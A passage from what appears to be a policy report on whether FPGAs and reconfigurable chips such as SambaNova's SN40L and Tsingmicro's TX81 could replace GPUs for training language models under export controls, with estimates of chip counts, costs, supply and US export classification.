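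The difficulty is knowing which designs are correct. Wang and colleagues retested 69 accepted designs on new text and under new conditions, and 45 failed at least once within the number of steps the original tests had required. Most failures involved memory delays, a reset during operation or a later position in the text. In many cases the circuit stored a wrong value several steps before its output changed.

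Such errors could be worse in training. The weights carry over from each step to the next, so a fault that corrupts them could affect the rest of the run. A slightly wrong gradient might only slow learning, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of poor settings.

Agents did much better when tests showed where an error began. Wang and colleagues accepted 144 of 384 attempts when agents saw only incorrect outputs, and 295 when the tests also identified the first incorrect stored value. A state could check training the same way by running a few steps on ordinary processors and comparing every gradient and weight with the FPGA's, but the program on the ordinary processors would have to reproduce the FPGA's rounding exactly.

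The designs in *AIChipBench* are also slow. The reference circuit for a model with 0.8 billion parameters generates about four tokens per second and uses 224 DSP blocks, while a VU37P has 40 times as many. In a separate test, agents tried to make a correct design at least 5% faster with almost no extra logic. The most successful agent did this in 184 of 384 attempts, with a median gain of 14.5%. These results provide little evidence about whether an agent could design a circuit that uses most of a large FPGA's multipliers and keeps them busy.

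Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, report a more ambitious project. Their company, Verkor, gave an agent a one-page request for an attention accelerator for inference. In about 80 hours, the agent designed the circuit, wrote tests and fitted the design to a large AMD FPGA at the requested speed of 125 megahertz. That is a quarter of Arctur's clock speed. The company tested the circuit with a real language model only in simulation, on texts of at most 64 tokens.

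The same agent added gradient summation to an open-source network switch in roughly four hours. The switch takes BF16 gradients from four ports, adds them in FP32 and sends the total back to all four. This is a small version of the collective communication that FPGA tools lack. However, engineers had written a detailed specification, and a four-port switch is far smaller than a network for thousands of chips.

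Timing closure is harder to automate without expert help. Gu and colleagues let agents modify finished designs to raise their clock speed. When the agents chose from nine procedures written by engineers, 98.2% of the results passed the checks, compared with 17.9% when they constructed their own. The agents raised the maximum clock speed by 20.3% on average using the engineers' procedures, repeated attempts and notes on what had worked before.

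Agents will probably reduce the burden substantially. A team that already had something like Arctur's library might adapt it to a new network in weeks instead of months, since agents do well when they start from a working design. But no agent in these studies built a training circuit, let alone one spread over several FPGAs. Agents also have to wait for the same slow software. One round of checks and synthesis for the 0.8-billion-parameter design takes 162 minutes, so a 12-hour attempt allows only four. People then have to review the work, which Krishna and colleagues call the main bottleneck. Coding agents can also write software for GPUs and other accelerators, so they don't necessarily make FPGAs more attractive by comparison.

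### Dependence on the manufacturer's software

Developers who use a library or an AI agent still need the manufacturer's design software. Levin and colleagues built Arctur's circuit with Vivado, and the agents in *LATCH* and *Design Conductor 2.0* depend on it too. Placement, routing and timing analysis require detailed data about each chip, which the manufacturer holds. Open-source tools can produce bitstreams for some small FPGAs, but there is no complete replacement for Vivado on chips as large as the VU37P.

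The software's cost is trivial compared with the hardware's. AMD's *Designed Around Your Needs*, a price and feature list, shows that the free version of Vivado doesn't support the VU37P's family. The cheapest version that does costs $1,200 a year, and permanent licences start at $4,395. HLS users need a licence too, because AMD's Vitis tools run Vivado for the final steps. A state needs licences only for its design teams, since it can load a finished bitstream onto any number of identical chips.

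Access is the more serious constraint. A manufacturer can refuse to sell licences or updates, and the software for a new chip may be available only from that manufacturer. A refusal would have less effect on older chips, because a state that already has a working version of the software can keep designing for the chips it supports, though without bug fixes or support for newer FPGAs. Levin and colleagues, for example, used Vivado 2022.1 for a paper they published in 2026.

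## Coarse-grained reconfigurable chips

FPGAs have low peak speeds and long build times because their owners can configure the circuits almost bit by bit. A coarse-grained reconfigurable chip lacks most of that flexibility. Its reconfigurable units are whole arithmetic and memory blocks, and each program sets how they connect. One such chip, the SN40L from the American company SambaNova, has about 100 times the VU37P's peak speed and can train language models. But companies sell these chips as AI accelerators, so they are little help to a state that wants to train on other kinds of hardware.

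### Whole arithmetic units instead of logic gates

The compiler for such a chip starts from the model's graph, which describes the model's operations and the data that passes between them. It assigns each operation to one or more arithmetic units, places memory units between them to hold intermediate results, and chooses routes for the data. Once the chip has loaded these settings, data streams from unit to unit, much as it does through Arctur's pipeline. A GPU's arithmetic units instead follow a stream of instructions and exchange most of their data through shared memory. AMD's AI engines are more similar to these chips, but each engine is a complete processor running its own program.

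The boundary between these chips and FPGAs is blurry. *A Survey on Coarse-Grained Reconfigurable Architectures from a Performance Perspective* (2020) notes that early designs often included lookup tables, and that one of them, Garp, worked on pieces of data only one or two bits wide.

Larger units allow much denser arithmetic and a faster clock, because the wiring inside each unit is permanent. Prabhakar, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *SambaNova SN40L*, give the chip's peak as 638 TFLOPS in BF16 and its clock frequency as below 2 gigahertz. It must therefore have at least

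638 × 10¹² ÷ (2 × 2 × 10⁹) ≈ 160,000 multiply-add units

or 25 times as many as Arctur's design fits on a VU37P. Part of that difference comes from manufacturing. The SN40L has two large dies made with a 5-nanometre process, while AMD's chip uses an older 16-nanometre one.

Programs should also compile much faster, in minutes instead of hours, although Prabhakar and colleagues publish no compile times. The software has only 2,080 compute and memory units to place and connect on an SN40L, compared with 1.3 million lookup tables on a VU37P. The manufacturer has also settled the timing inside and between those units, so programmers don't have to handle timing closure.

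Getting good performance still takes work. The SN40L's compiler relies partly on hints from programmers, and bursts of data on the chip's internal network can slow a whole program. SambaNova's engineers used counters built into the hardware to find these bottlenecks.

The tradeoff is less choice of formats and circuits than an FPGA offers. The SN40L's vector circuits support FP32, BF16 and INT32, and its owner can't add an 18-bit or 4-bit format as an FPGA designer could. This matters little for training in BF16. Prabhakar and colleagues also list no FP8 mode, which may matter more.

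### SambaNova's three tiers of memory

SambaNova calls its chips reconfigurable dataflow units. Each of the SN40L's 1,040 compute units can act as a grid of multipliers for matrix multiplication or as a pipeline for simpler operations, such as normalisation. Another 1,040 units provide on-chip memory and can rearrange data as they store it. The table compares the chip with a VU37P and an H100.

| | VU37P | SN40L | H100 |
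|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, TFLOPS | 6.36 (18-bit float) | 638 (BF16) | 989 (BF16) |
| HBM, gigabytes | 8 | 64 | 80 |
| HBM bandwidth, GB/s | 461 | 1,800 | 3,350 |
| Operations per byte needed to reach peak | 14 | 354 | 295 |
| Parameters that fit in HBM at 16 bytes each, billions | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |

The SN40L's HBM is slow relative to its arithmetic, even compared with a GPU's. *SnapStream* (2025), a later paper on the chip, gives an even lower bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second. SambaNova compensates with fusion, which runs several operations as one pipeline and keeps the intermediate results on the chip.

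Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate this with part of a Fourier transform, in which two matrix multiplications have simpler steps between them. If the chip writes every intermediate result to outside memory, it performs 39.5 operations per byte. Fusing the first three steps raises this to 102.6, and fusing everything raises it to 410.4. On the SN40L, the roofline limits are:

- no fusion: 39.5 × 1.8 ≈ 71 TFLOPS
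- partial fusion: 102.6 × 1.8 ≈ 185 TFLOPS
- full fusion: the chip's peak of 638 TFLOPS

Programmers can fuse operations on GPUs too, but Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the compiler can fuse longer and more irregular sequences on their chip. Training gains less than this example suggests, because the chip still has to save many of the intermediate results for the backward pass.

Each SN40L has 520 megabytes of memory on the chip and 64 gigabytes of HBM, and can have 1.5 terabytes of DDR memory attached directly to it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the 16-bit weights and gradients would take up 28 gigabytes of HBM, leaving 36 gigabytes for activations. The reference weights and Adam's averages, another 84 gigabytes, could go in DDR. Reading and rewriting them at 200 gigabytes per second would take 0.84 seconds per step. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, computing on 64 texts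 of 4,096 tokens would take about 43 seconds, so using DDR would add about 2% to the time per step. One SN40L could therefore hold a training job that needs at least 14 VU37Ps.

Chips can also send data directly to each other without going through HBM or DDR, and the compiler can build gradient exchange into the same pipeline as the computation.

### What SambaNova has trained

Prabhakar and colleagues ran training workloads for two language models on a machine with eight SN40Ls. One was the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, with texts of about 4,000 tokens. The other was a 13-billion-parameter GPT model in which 87.5% of the weights are zero. Fusing operations made training 1.5 to 3 times as fast as running each one separately on the same chips.

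This is better evidence than exists for any FPGA on language models of this size, but Prabhakar and colleagues don't report the chip's sustained training speed, in TFLOPS or tokens per second, or compare the chip with GPUs for training. Assuming 40% utilisation, a figure borrowed from GPUs, the SN40L would sustain about 255 TFLOPS, as much as 55 VU37Ps at the speed they reached on ResNet-50.

The paper's best-known results are for inference. Its trillion-parameter system is a collection of 150 separate models derived from Llama 2, many of which other developers had already fine-tuned, so nobody trained a trillion-parameter model on SambaNova's chips. The reported 3.7-fold advantage over Nvidia's DGX H100 server, also for inference, compares measurements on SambaNova's machine with estimates for Nvidia's. Much of that advantage comes from switching quickly between models.

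SambaNova has since moved away from training, at least in its marketing. In November 2025, *SnapStream* still described the SN40L as a chip for training and inference. In *SambaNova scales dataflow for AI inference*, Peddie (2026) explains that the SN40L's successor, the SN50, is aimed at decoding, the phase of inference that generates text one token at a time. In *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*, Deutscher (2026) describes the whole company as an inference business.

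Recent products fit that description. A company press release, *SambaNova SN50 Chips to Power Supermicro's New Inference Racks* (2026), announces racks that work alongside Nvidia GPUs. *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads* (Peddie, 2026) describes another system, in which Intel's GPUs process the prompt and SN50s generate the answer. Processing a prompt resembles the forward pass of training, since the chip handles many tokens at once and does a lot of arithmetic, and SambaNova and Intel gave this work to the GPUs. SambaNova may still accept training customers, but a buyer who trained models on the SN50 in 2026 would be using it for something other than its advertised purpose.

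### Tsingmicro's claims

A state cut off from American chips would find a domestic supplier more useful. China has Tsingmicro, which was founded in 2018 and grew out of Tsinghua University's Reconfigurable Computing Lab. Yin Shouyi, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of the company, argues that China should improve chip architecture, manufacturing and packaging together because it can't rely on smaller transistors alone. Caixin's *Tsing Micro Raises Over 2 Billion Yuan in State-Backed Round* (2025) reports that a state-owned Beijing power group led the company's funding round of about $283 million.

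Tsingmicro's data-centre product is the TX81. TMTPost's *China Eyes Breakthroughs in AI Chip Power as Global Arms Race Accelerates* gives 512 TFLOPS in FP16 for a TX81 "module" and 4 PFLOPS for a server, which would correspond to eight modules. The company's largest system links 4,096 chips and exceeds 500 PFLOPS in an unstated number format, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (环球网, 2026). That is about 122 TFLOPS per chip, which appears much lower than the figure for a module.

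The two sets of figures agree if each module contains four chips of 128 TFLOPS:

4,096 × 128 × 10¹² ≈ 524 × 10¹⁵

On that reading, a TX81 chip's peak speed is about an eighth of an H100's and 20 times a VU37P's, and the whole system's peak matches that of about 530 H100s. These are all the maker's claimed peaks, and none of these reports gives a sustained training speed.

Tsingmicro says it uses a mature manufacturing process but does not name the node. Li Bin, its vice-president for software, told Huanqiu that conventional chips effectively use less than 40% of their transistors, while Tsingmicro's reconfigurable design uses more than 70%. If true, the same number of transistors would do about 1.8 times as much useful work. This would make up for part of a manufacturing disadvantage, but the company offers no benchmark to support the claim.

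The TX81 also uses ordinary DDR memory instead of HBM, which is hard for China to obtain. Tsingmicro says its architecture solves the resulting bandwidth problem inside the chip. Fusion can help with only some of the memory traffic that training creates. With the same DDR bandwidth as an SN40L, a 128-TFLOPS chip would need 640 operations per byte to reach its peak, more than twice as many as an H100. Tsingmicro's next generation is supposed to stack memory directly on the processor and be two to three times as fast.

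Its chips connect in a mesh and pass data to one another without separate network switches. The company claims this cuts the cost of connecting 4,000 chips by about 90%. Combining gradients in a ring works well on a mesh, but models that need more traffic between distant chips would benefit less.

### Deployed for inference, unproven in training

Tsingmicro has shipped more than 30 million chips, according to KrASIA's *Tsing Micro nears becoming China's first listed reconfigurable chip company*. That total includes small chips for devices such as cameras, so it is a poor measure of data-centre use. KrASIA also reports more than a dozen computing centres with at least 1,000 Tsingmicro cards each. An AI-generated summary beside Caixin's article puts deliveries at nearly 20,000 accelerator cards, which is consistent with KrASIA's report. Huanqiu describes centres on the scale of 10,000 cards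 in more than ten provinces. If each centre had that many, the total would be much larger.

Together, 20,000 cards would match the peak speed of about 2,600 H100s if each card held one 128-TFLOPS chip, or about 10,400 if each were a 512-TFLOPS module. Even the lower figure would be enough to train a useful language model if the cards were in one place and used efficiently.

Most of the specific evidence concerns inference. In April 2026, Tsingmicro was one of ten Chinese chip companies whose hardware could run DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release, but the software package for this was an inference version. Featherless' *Qwen3.8-27B-BF16-tsingmicro-FlagOS* (2026) lists another finished model that developers adapted for Tsingmicro's chips.

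Huanqiu says that the 4,096-chip system has gone into service at a Beijing computing site and supports both training and inference of large models, but no model trained on it is named. Tsingmicro claims compatibility with all the core components of FlagOS, an open-source software stack for many kinds of AI chip. These components include software for dividing a model among chips and for communication between them, so the company may already have much of the software that FPGA teams lack.

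A demonstration in March 2026 tempers that claim. Chun Jun (纯钧, 2026) reports in *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* that the developers of FlagOS had validated complete training runs on chips from six Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads but not Tsingmicro. A cluster of 1,000 Hygon cards trained a model with 32 billion parameters. Tsingmicro's absence doesn't prove that its chips can't train models, but the six companies have much stronger evidence that theirs can.

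### Does the idea of a substitute still apply?

Coarse-grained chips meet the first four premises far better than FPGAs. They have fast BF16 arithmetic, a way to keep the arithmetic units in use, enough memory in SambaNova's case, and compilers that start from an ordinary model. Their drawback as substitutes is that they are AI accelerators themselves, whether a state buys or builds them.

The industry already treats coarse-grained reconfigurable chips as AI accelerators. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* discusses SambaNova's chips alongside custom accelerators such as Google's TPU, and KrASIA reports that some people in the industry call reconfigurable AI chips "general-purpose TPUs". A rule based on speed would also catch them. The BF16 peak of SambaNova's SN40L gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 10,200, compared with 225 for the DSP blocks of a VU37P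 FPGA in INT8.

SambaNova depends on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, advanced packaging and HBM, as Nvidia does. A state that can't buy H100s has little reason to expect it could buy SN40Ls, and US presumptions about advanced chips from foundries make it harder to have a similar design manufactured abroad.

The label arguably depends on marketing. An array of multipliers and memories can both process radar signals and train a neural network, and a manufacturer could sell it for radar. Buyers use the AI engines in AMD's Versal chips in cars and radar systems, for example. But the better a chip is at training, the harder it would be to pass off as a radar processor. A radar processor with hundreds of BF16 TFLOPS, stacks of HBM and a PyTorch compiler would attract attention under any rule based on specifications.

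Tsingmicro's TX81 is a more convincing alternative for a state that is cut off from imports, because it needs neither an American designer nor HBM. Whether it adds to China's total computing power depends on its unnamed manufacturing process. If the TX81 uses the same production lines as other Chinese accelerators, every wafer it uses is unavailable for them. If it uses an older process with spare capacity, it would add to the total. In both cases China would be making its own accelerators, which is a different strategy from training on chips that nobody counts as AI hardware. Training on such chips still depends on buying enough FPGAs to make up for their low speed.

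## How many FPGAs a training run would need

At the speed reported for Arctur, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 250,000 FPGAs for 100 days and draw 29 megawatts. About 2,900 H100s could do the same work. The FPGAs would cost roughly twelve times as much, and the industry would probably need years to supply them. Small language models and many kinds of fine-tuning need far fewer chips, but a state could do that work with a handful of GPUs.

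### The calculation

The number of chips depends on the size of the run, the speed each chip sustains and the time available:

chips = total operations ÷ (sustained speed per chip × seconds)

A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Levin and colleagues give 443.5 TFLOPS for a block of 96 FPGAs, a figure that appears to be extrapolated from a test on 12. In 100 days, one block would perform

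443.5 × 10¹² × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.83 × 10²¹ operations

A run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore need about 2,610 blocks, or 250,000 FPGAs, in 163 racks. At 11 kilowatts each, the blocks would draw 28.7 megawatts.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes and chips. The VC2802 is the Versal chip with a BF16 peak of about 101 TFLOPS.

| Chip | Sustained TFLOPS | Chips for 10²⁴ | Chips for 10²⁵ | Chips for 10²⁶ |
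|---|---|---|---|---|
| VU37P in Arctur | 4.62 | 25,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
| VC2802 at 10% utilisation | 10.1 | 11,500 | 115,000 | 1.15 million |
| VC2802 at 30% utilisation | 30.3 | 3,800 | 38,000 | 380,000 |
| H100 at 40% utilisation | 396 | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 |

One H100 does the work of about 86 VU37Ps, so an Arctur block is only slightly faster than one H100. The H100s for a training run of 10²⁵ operations would draw about 3.7 megawatts, based on the 10.2-kilowatt maximum power draw of Nvidia's eight-GPU server.

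The two utilisation rates for the VC2802 are guesses, because nobody has published a measurement for large-scale training. The lower one may be more realistic, because the chip has far too little memory bandwidth for steps that do little arithmetic. AMD Xilinx lists at most 102.4 gigabytes per second, even with low-power DDR.

A state could use fewer chips by training for longer. Over a year instead of 100 days, the 10²⁵ run would need about 69,000 VU37Ps, but the finished model would be further behind its competitors.

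### What the totals leave out

Arctur's speed figure comes from an image network, and no one has shown that a large transformer would run as fast. With a general-purpose matrix engine at 30% utilisation, the 10²⁵ run would need about 600,000 VU37Ps.

The 2,610 blocks have about 2 petabytes of HBM, which is enough memory, but keeping so many slow chips busy is harder. Suppose the run trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens. One copy needs 3.2 terabytes and would occupy five blocks, so the system would hold 522 copies. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with batches of up to 16 million tokens. A batch of that size contains about 3,900 texts of 4,096 tokens, or only seven or eight for each copy.

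If each of the 480 FPGAs in a copy were a separate pipeline stage, they would be idle more than 98% of the time. Engineers could reduce that to about 9% by having five chips share each stage, which leaves 96 stages, and feeding in the texts 32 tokens at a time. This looks feasible with Arctur's links, but it is much more complicated than the design Levin and colleagues tested.

Failures would also be frequent. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, 250,000 FPGAs would have one about every 12 minutes. The true rate could be lower, because a VU37P uses much less power than an H100. Stray particles can also flip the bits that configure an FPGA, which changes its circuit until the system reloads those bits. Software would have to isolate the affected copy of the model and let the other copies continue.

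The 29-megawatt figure is probably low. Levin and colleagues estimate 0.21 megawatts for a rack of 16 blocks, which comes to 13 kilowatts per block and 34 megawatts in total. They also give a limit of 16 kilowatts per block for floating-point work, so a cautious operator would provide 42 megawatts. Cooling plant, storage and the host machines that feed in data might add to this. Even so, 42 megawatts is modest for an AI data centre, and a shortage of electricity is unlikely to stop a state at this scale. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need ten times as much power.

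Finally, developers do many experiments before a final training run. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a project to generate a synthetic training corpus used 16,044 H100-hours, of which only 6,145 went into the final corpus. A state would probably run its experiments on whatever GPUs it had.

### Models at each scale

Published figures show what these amounts of computation can buy:

| Model | Operations | VU37Ps for 100 days | H100s for 100 days |
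|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10²² | 1,430 | 17 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large, continued training only | 4.6 × 10²³ | 11,500 | 135 |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 33,000 | 380 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 43,000 | 500 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Up to 2.5 million | Up to 29,000 |

The smallest entry comes from *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a small language model trained in about 250,000 GPU-hours, nearly all on A100s, at an average utilisation of 21%. A single Arctur rack running at its projected speed would take 93 days to do the same amount of arithmetic.

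*UberWeb* (2026) estimates the computation for Trinity Large and Qwen3-8B, two models with public weights, by multiplying parameters by tokens by six. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Only those 13 billion count towards the computation, but all 400 billion take up memory. Arctur has about nine times as much HBM as an H100 for the same sustained speed, so this design suits it well. The drawback is that different tokens use different parameters, so the work on each chip varies, and a fixed pipeline runs best when the work is constant.

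At the frontier, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed training figures for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote that some took considerably less, in a post covered by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

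These disclosures show that training a capable model takes less compute than outsiders had assumed, but they don't make it practical to train frontier models on FPGAs. Training a Claude model with a tenth of the limit would still require a quarter of a million VU37Ps. It would also require Anthropic's methods, which are probably more efficient than those available to a state working on its own.

### Algorithmic efficiency

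The number of chips needed for a given level of capability falls every year as developers find better training methods and better data. If the computation required falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years

chips needed = chips needed today ÷ gᵗ

Estimates of g vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses about three, so a model that needs 10,000 H100s to train today would need about 1,000 in two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

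Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at six. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and assumed that for models trained in the same way it rises with the logarithm of the training computation, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, getting an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly reduction in computation is therefore

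e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is fragile because it depends heavily on k, which differs between Llama generations. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly later models match an existing capability with less computation, which is close to the position of a state trying to catch up. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60 as the plausible range.

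The next table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today and shows how many VU37Ps a 100-day run would need later.

| Yearly reduction | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 840,000 | 280,000 | 93,000 |
| 6 times | 420,000 | 70,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 times | 250,000 | 25,000 | 2,500 |

At the middle rate, a state could match today's frontier in three years with eight Arctur racks. Its actual rate of progress would probably be lower, partly because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage in those experiments was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from developers running larger jobs,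 which a state short of computing power can't do. For runs of about 10²³ operations, the same experiments imply progress of only 2.23-fold a year, although that figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

Another reason is that much of the gain probably comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. A state can generate such text with open-weight models, but it needs inference hardware to do so and can only build on models that others have released.

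Efficiency gains help GPUs at least as much as FPGAs, so a state would still need about 86 VU37Ps to replace one H100. New methods may also need new circuits on FPGAs, which would delay the methods' adoption. Meanwhile, the state's rivals would benefit from new hardware. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

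### How many large FPGAs are for sale

The FPGA industry is small compared with the market for AI chips. In 2024, AMD's embedded division, which contains the former Xilinx business, had revenue of about $3.6 billion, Altera had $1.54 billion, and Lattice had about $0.5 billion. Lattice specializes in small FPGAs, and none of its chips are large enough to matter for AI training.

Large FPGAs are much cheaper on complete cards than as separate chips. Distributors charge tens of thousands of dollars for a single large Virtex chip. Xilinx launched the Alveo U55C card in 2021 at $4,395, and its FPGA has as many DSP blocks as a VU37P and twice the HBM. AMD's newer Alveo V80 card had a list price of $9,495.

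At the U55C's price, 250,000 FPGAs would cost

250,000 × $4,395 ≈ $1.1 billion

or about a fifth of AMD's embedded revenue and Altera's revenue combined. Most of that revenue comes from smaller FPGAs and, in AMD's case, embedded processors. Neither company publishes the share from chips as large as the VU37P. If it were a tenth, and every chip sold at the U55C's price, the two companies would sell about 117,000 a year. A state would then have to buy their entire output for more than two years to reach 250,000, and for over 20 years to reach the 2.5 million needed for 10²⁶ operations. At higher prices, the same revenue would correspond to even fewer chips.

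Supply reflects demand, so AMD could order more chips from its foundry. But it would have to agree to a huge order from a single customer, and that customer would be hard to hide. Enough Versal chips with AI engines would be easier to obtain, since a training run of 10²⁵ operations might need only 38,000. That estimate assumes 30% utilisation, which nobody has demonstrated.

### Fleets that already exist

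A state might instead use FPGAs that are already installed. AWS rents servers with up to eight VU47Ps each. The VU47P is a close relative of the VU37P and has 16 gigabytes of HBM. Alibaba and Huawei have offered cloud servers with the VU9P, an older chip without HBM. Microsoft began putting FPGAs in most of its new cloud servers around 2015, mainly to handle network traffic and speed up web search. None of these companies publishes how many FPGAs it currently has.

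Microsoft's fleet may well be the largest, but its FPGAs are spread across many sites, with one or a few per server, and the servers need them for networking. Most of these FPGAs are also smaller than a VU37P. Chinese cloud fleets would be easier for China to take over, but training on them would require new links between the cards.

AWS charged $1.65 an hour for a server with one FPGA in its older F1 series. At that price, renting FPGAs for the 10²⁵ run would cost roughly $1 billion, even if the older chips were as fast as VU37Ps. The run takes about 600 million FPGA-hours, compared with 7 million H100-hours.

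Chip designers own another group of large FPGAs, inside machines from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys that they use to test a new processor's design before manufacturing it. Many of these machines contain AMD's VU19P, one of the largest FPGAs ever made. The VU19P has about three times as much logic as a VU37P but only 3,840 DSP blocks and no HBM. At the same speed per DSP block, the 10²⁵ run would take about 590,000 VU19Ps. A country that wants its own accelerators would also have good reason to keep using these machines to design chips.

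### Chinese FPGAs

Arctur shows that a Russian team can build a training system, but an American company designed its FPGAs, and Russia would have to import more despite export controls. China has several FPGA makers. The table lists their largest well-documented devices as of 2025, using each maker's own method of counting size.

| Maker | Device | Approximate logic cells |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan Microelectronics | JFM7VX690T | 690,000 |
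| Anlogic | PH1A400 | 400,000 |
| Pango | PG2T390H | 390,000 |
| Gowin | GW5AT-138 | 138,000 |

By comparison, Levin and colleagues count more than 270 million logic cells in an Arctur block, or about 2.8 million per FPGA. Fudan's device therefore has about a quarter as many logic cells as a VU37P, and the others have far fewer.

Fudan's chip closely follows the Xilinx Virtex-7 690T, which has 3,600 DSP blocks. Its older 28-nanometre process makes 500 megahertz unrealistic for a complete design. At an assumed 300 megahertz, and with the same efficiency as Arctur, it would sustain

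4.62 × (3,600 ÷ 9,024) × (300 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.1 TFLOPS

The 10²⁵ run would then take more than a million chips, and an EngGPT2-sized run would take about 6,000. These chips have no HBM, so they might not reach even this speed on a large model.

Chinese makers are unlikely to produce a million large FPGAs soon. Anlogic's total revenue in 2024 was about 650 million yuan ($90 million), mostly from smaller devices. Fudan's FPGA business is larger, but many of its customers need specialised chips in small numbers. Fudan has been developing larger FPGAs with smaller transistors, and a training run would need fewer of these. But China's more advanced production lines can also make AI accelerators, which give far more training speed per wafer.

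### Cost compared with GPUs

At a typical price of about $30,000 each, the 2,900 H100s for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $88 million. The VU37Ps would cost $1.1 billion at the U55C's price, or 12.5 times as much. Both figures leave out servers and networks, and ready-made cards don't have the fast links that Arctur relies on. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would add only about $7 million for the FPGAs and $1 million for the H100s over 100 days.

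A state under export controls can't buy H100s at the normal price, so the premium it would have to pay matters more. Dividing the FPGAs' cost by the number of H100s gives the break-even price:

$1.1 billion ÷ 2,926 ≈ $376,000 per H100

VU37Ps would be cheaper than smuggled H100s only if the H100s cost more than twelve times their usual price. If a VC2802 card cost as much as a U55C, the break-even price for an H100 would be about $57,000 at 30% utilisation of the VC2802 and $172,000 at 10%. The lower figure is less than twice the normal price of an H100, so Versal chips could be worth buying if they were easy to obtain and engineers could achieve good utilisation.

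FPGAs cost less per training run if the buyer keeps them for years. The 1,430 cards for an EngGPT2-sized run would cost about $6.3 million. Over four years they could complete 14 such runs, at about $450,000 each plus electricity and staff. *EngGPT2* puts the cost of its training at €500,000, assuming A100s at €2 an hour. A state that already owned FPGAs and used them continuously might therefore pay no more per run than if it rented A100s. This comparison depends on Arctur's projected speed and on the A100s' low utilisation of 21%. H100s at 40% utilisation would need only about 40,000 GPU-hours for the same run.

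### Fine-tuning and small models

Fine-tuning can take much less computation than training from scratch. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the adaptation of existing models for national use, includes a stage that changed a small model's values. It took 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 49 hours on a single Nvidia B200. One Arctur block would take about three days. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of specialised text would need even less:

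6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

At its reported speed, the same block could finish that in under three hours.

More ambitious adaptation takes an amount of computation closer to that of training a new model. The full adaptation process for Thomson-1.0-Large took about 4.6 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as EngGPT2. Most of these went into further training on long texts and into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate many answers, and FPGAs have been slow at generating text with large models.

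The most plausible use of FPGAs in AI training is for small specialised models. A state might want to classify radar signals or satellite images with networks like ResNet-50, which Arctur has already trained on 12 FPGAs. The state could reuse the same circuit for new data, so the months of design work would serve many training runs. This would also suit an army or intelligence agency that already owns FPGAs for other purposes.

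But even a state under tight controls can probably get the GPUs for this work. An EngGPT2-sized run needs only 17 H100s for 100 days, and fine-tuning often needs just a few gaming GPUs. FPGAs would be most valuable for runs that take hundreds or thousands of H100s, since that many are harder to smuggle, but those runs require tens or hundreds of thousands of FPGAs.

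## How US export controls treat FPGAs

The sixth premise, that FPGAs escape the rules on AI chips, is only partly true under US export law. A VU37P FPGA scores less than a tenth of the level at which a chip always counts as an AI accelerator, but an older rule on programmable logic covers it, and exporters need a licence to send one to China. The VC2802, AMD's Versal chip with 304 AI engines, probably counts as an AI chip. Russia can't legally import either chip.

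Exporters classify each item under an export control classification number (ECCN), which determines the licence rules. Two ECCNs matter most for FPGAs, and one chip can meet the criteria for both. ECCN 3A001 covers general electronics, including programmable logic, and 3A090 covers chips capable of serious AI work.

### The older test

According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, paragraph 3A001.a.7 applies to a programmable logic device that has either of the following:

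- more than 700 digital inputs and outputs
- a total one-way transceiver speed of 500 gigabits per second or more

The second figure is the peak speed of one transceiver multiplied by the number on the chip. The VU37P's total of 3.1 terabits per second is more than six times the limit, and the rule would cover a chip with only sixteen of the same transceivers.

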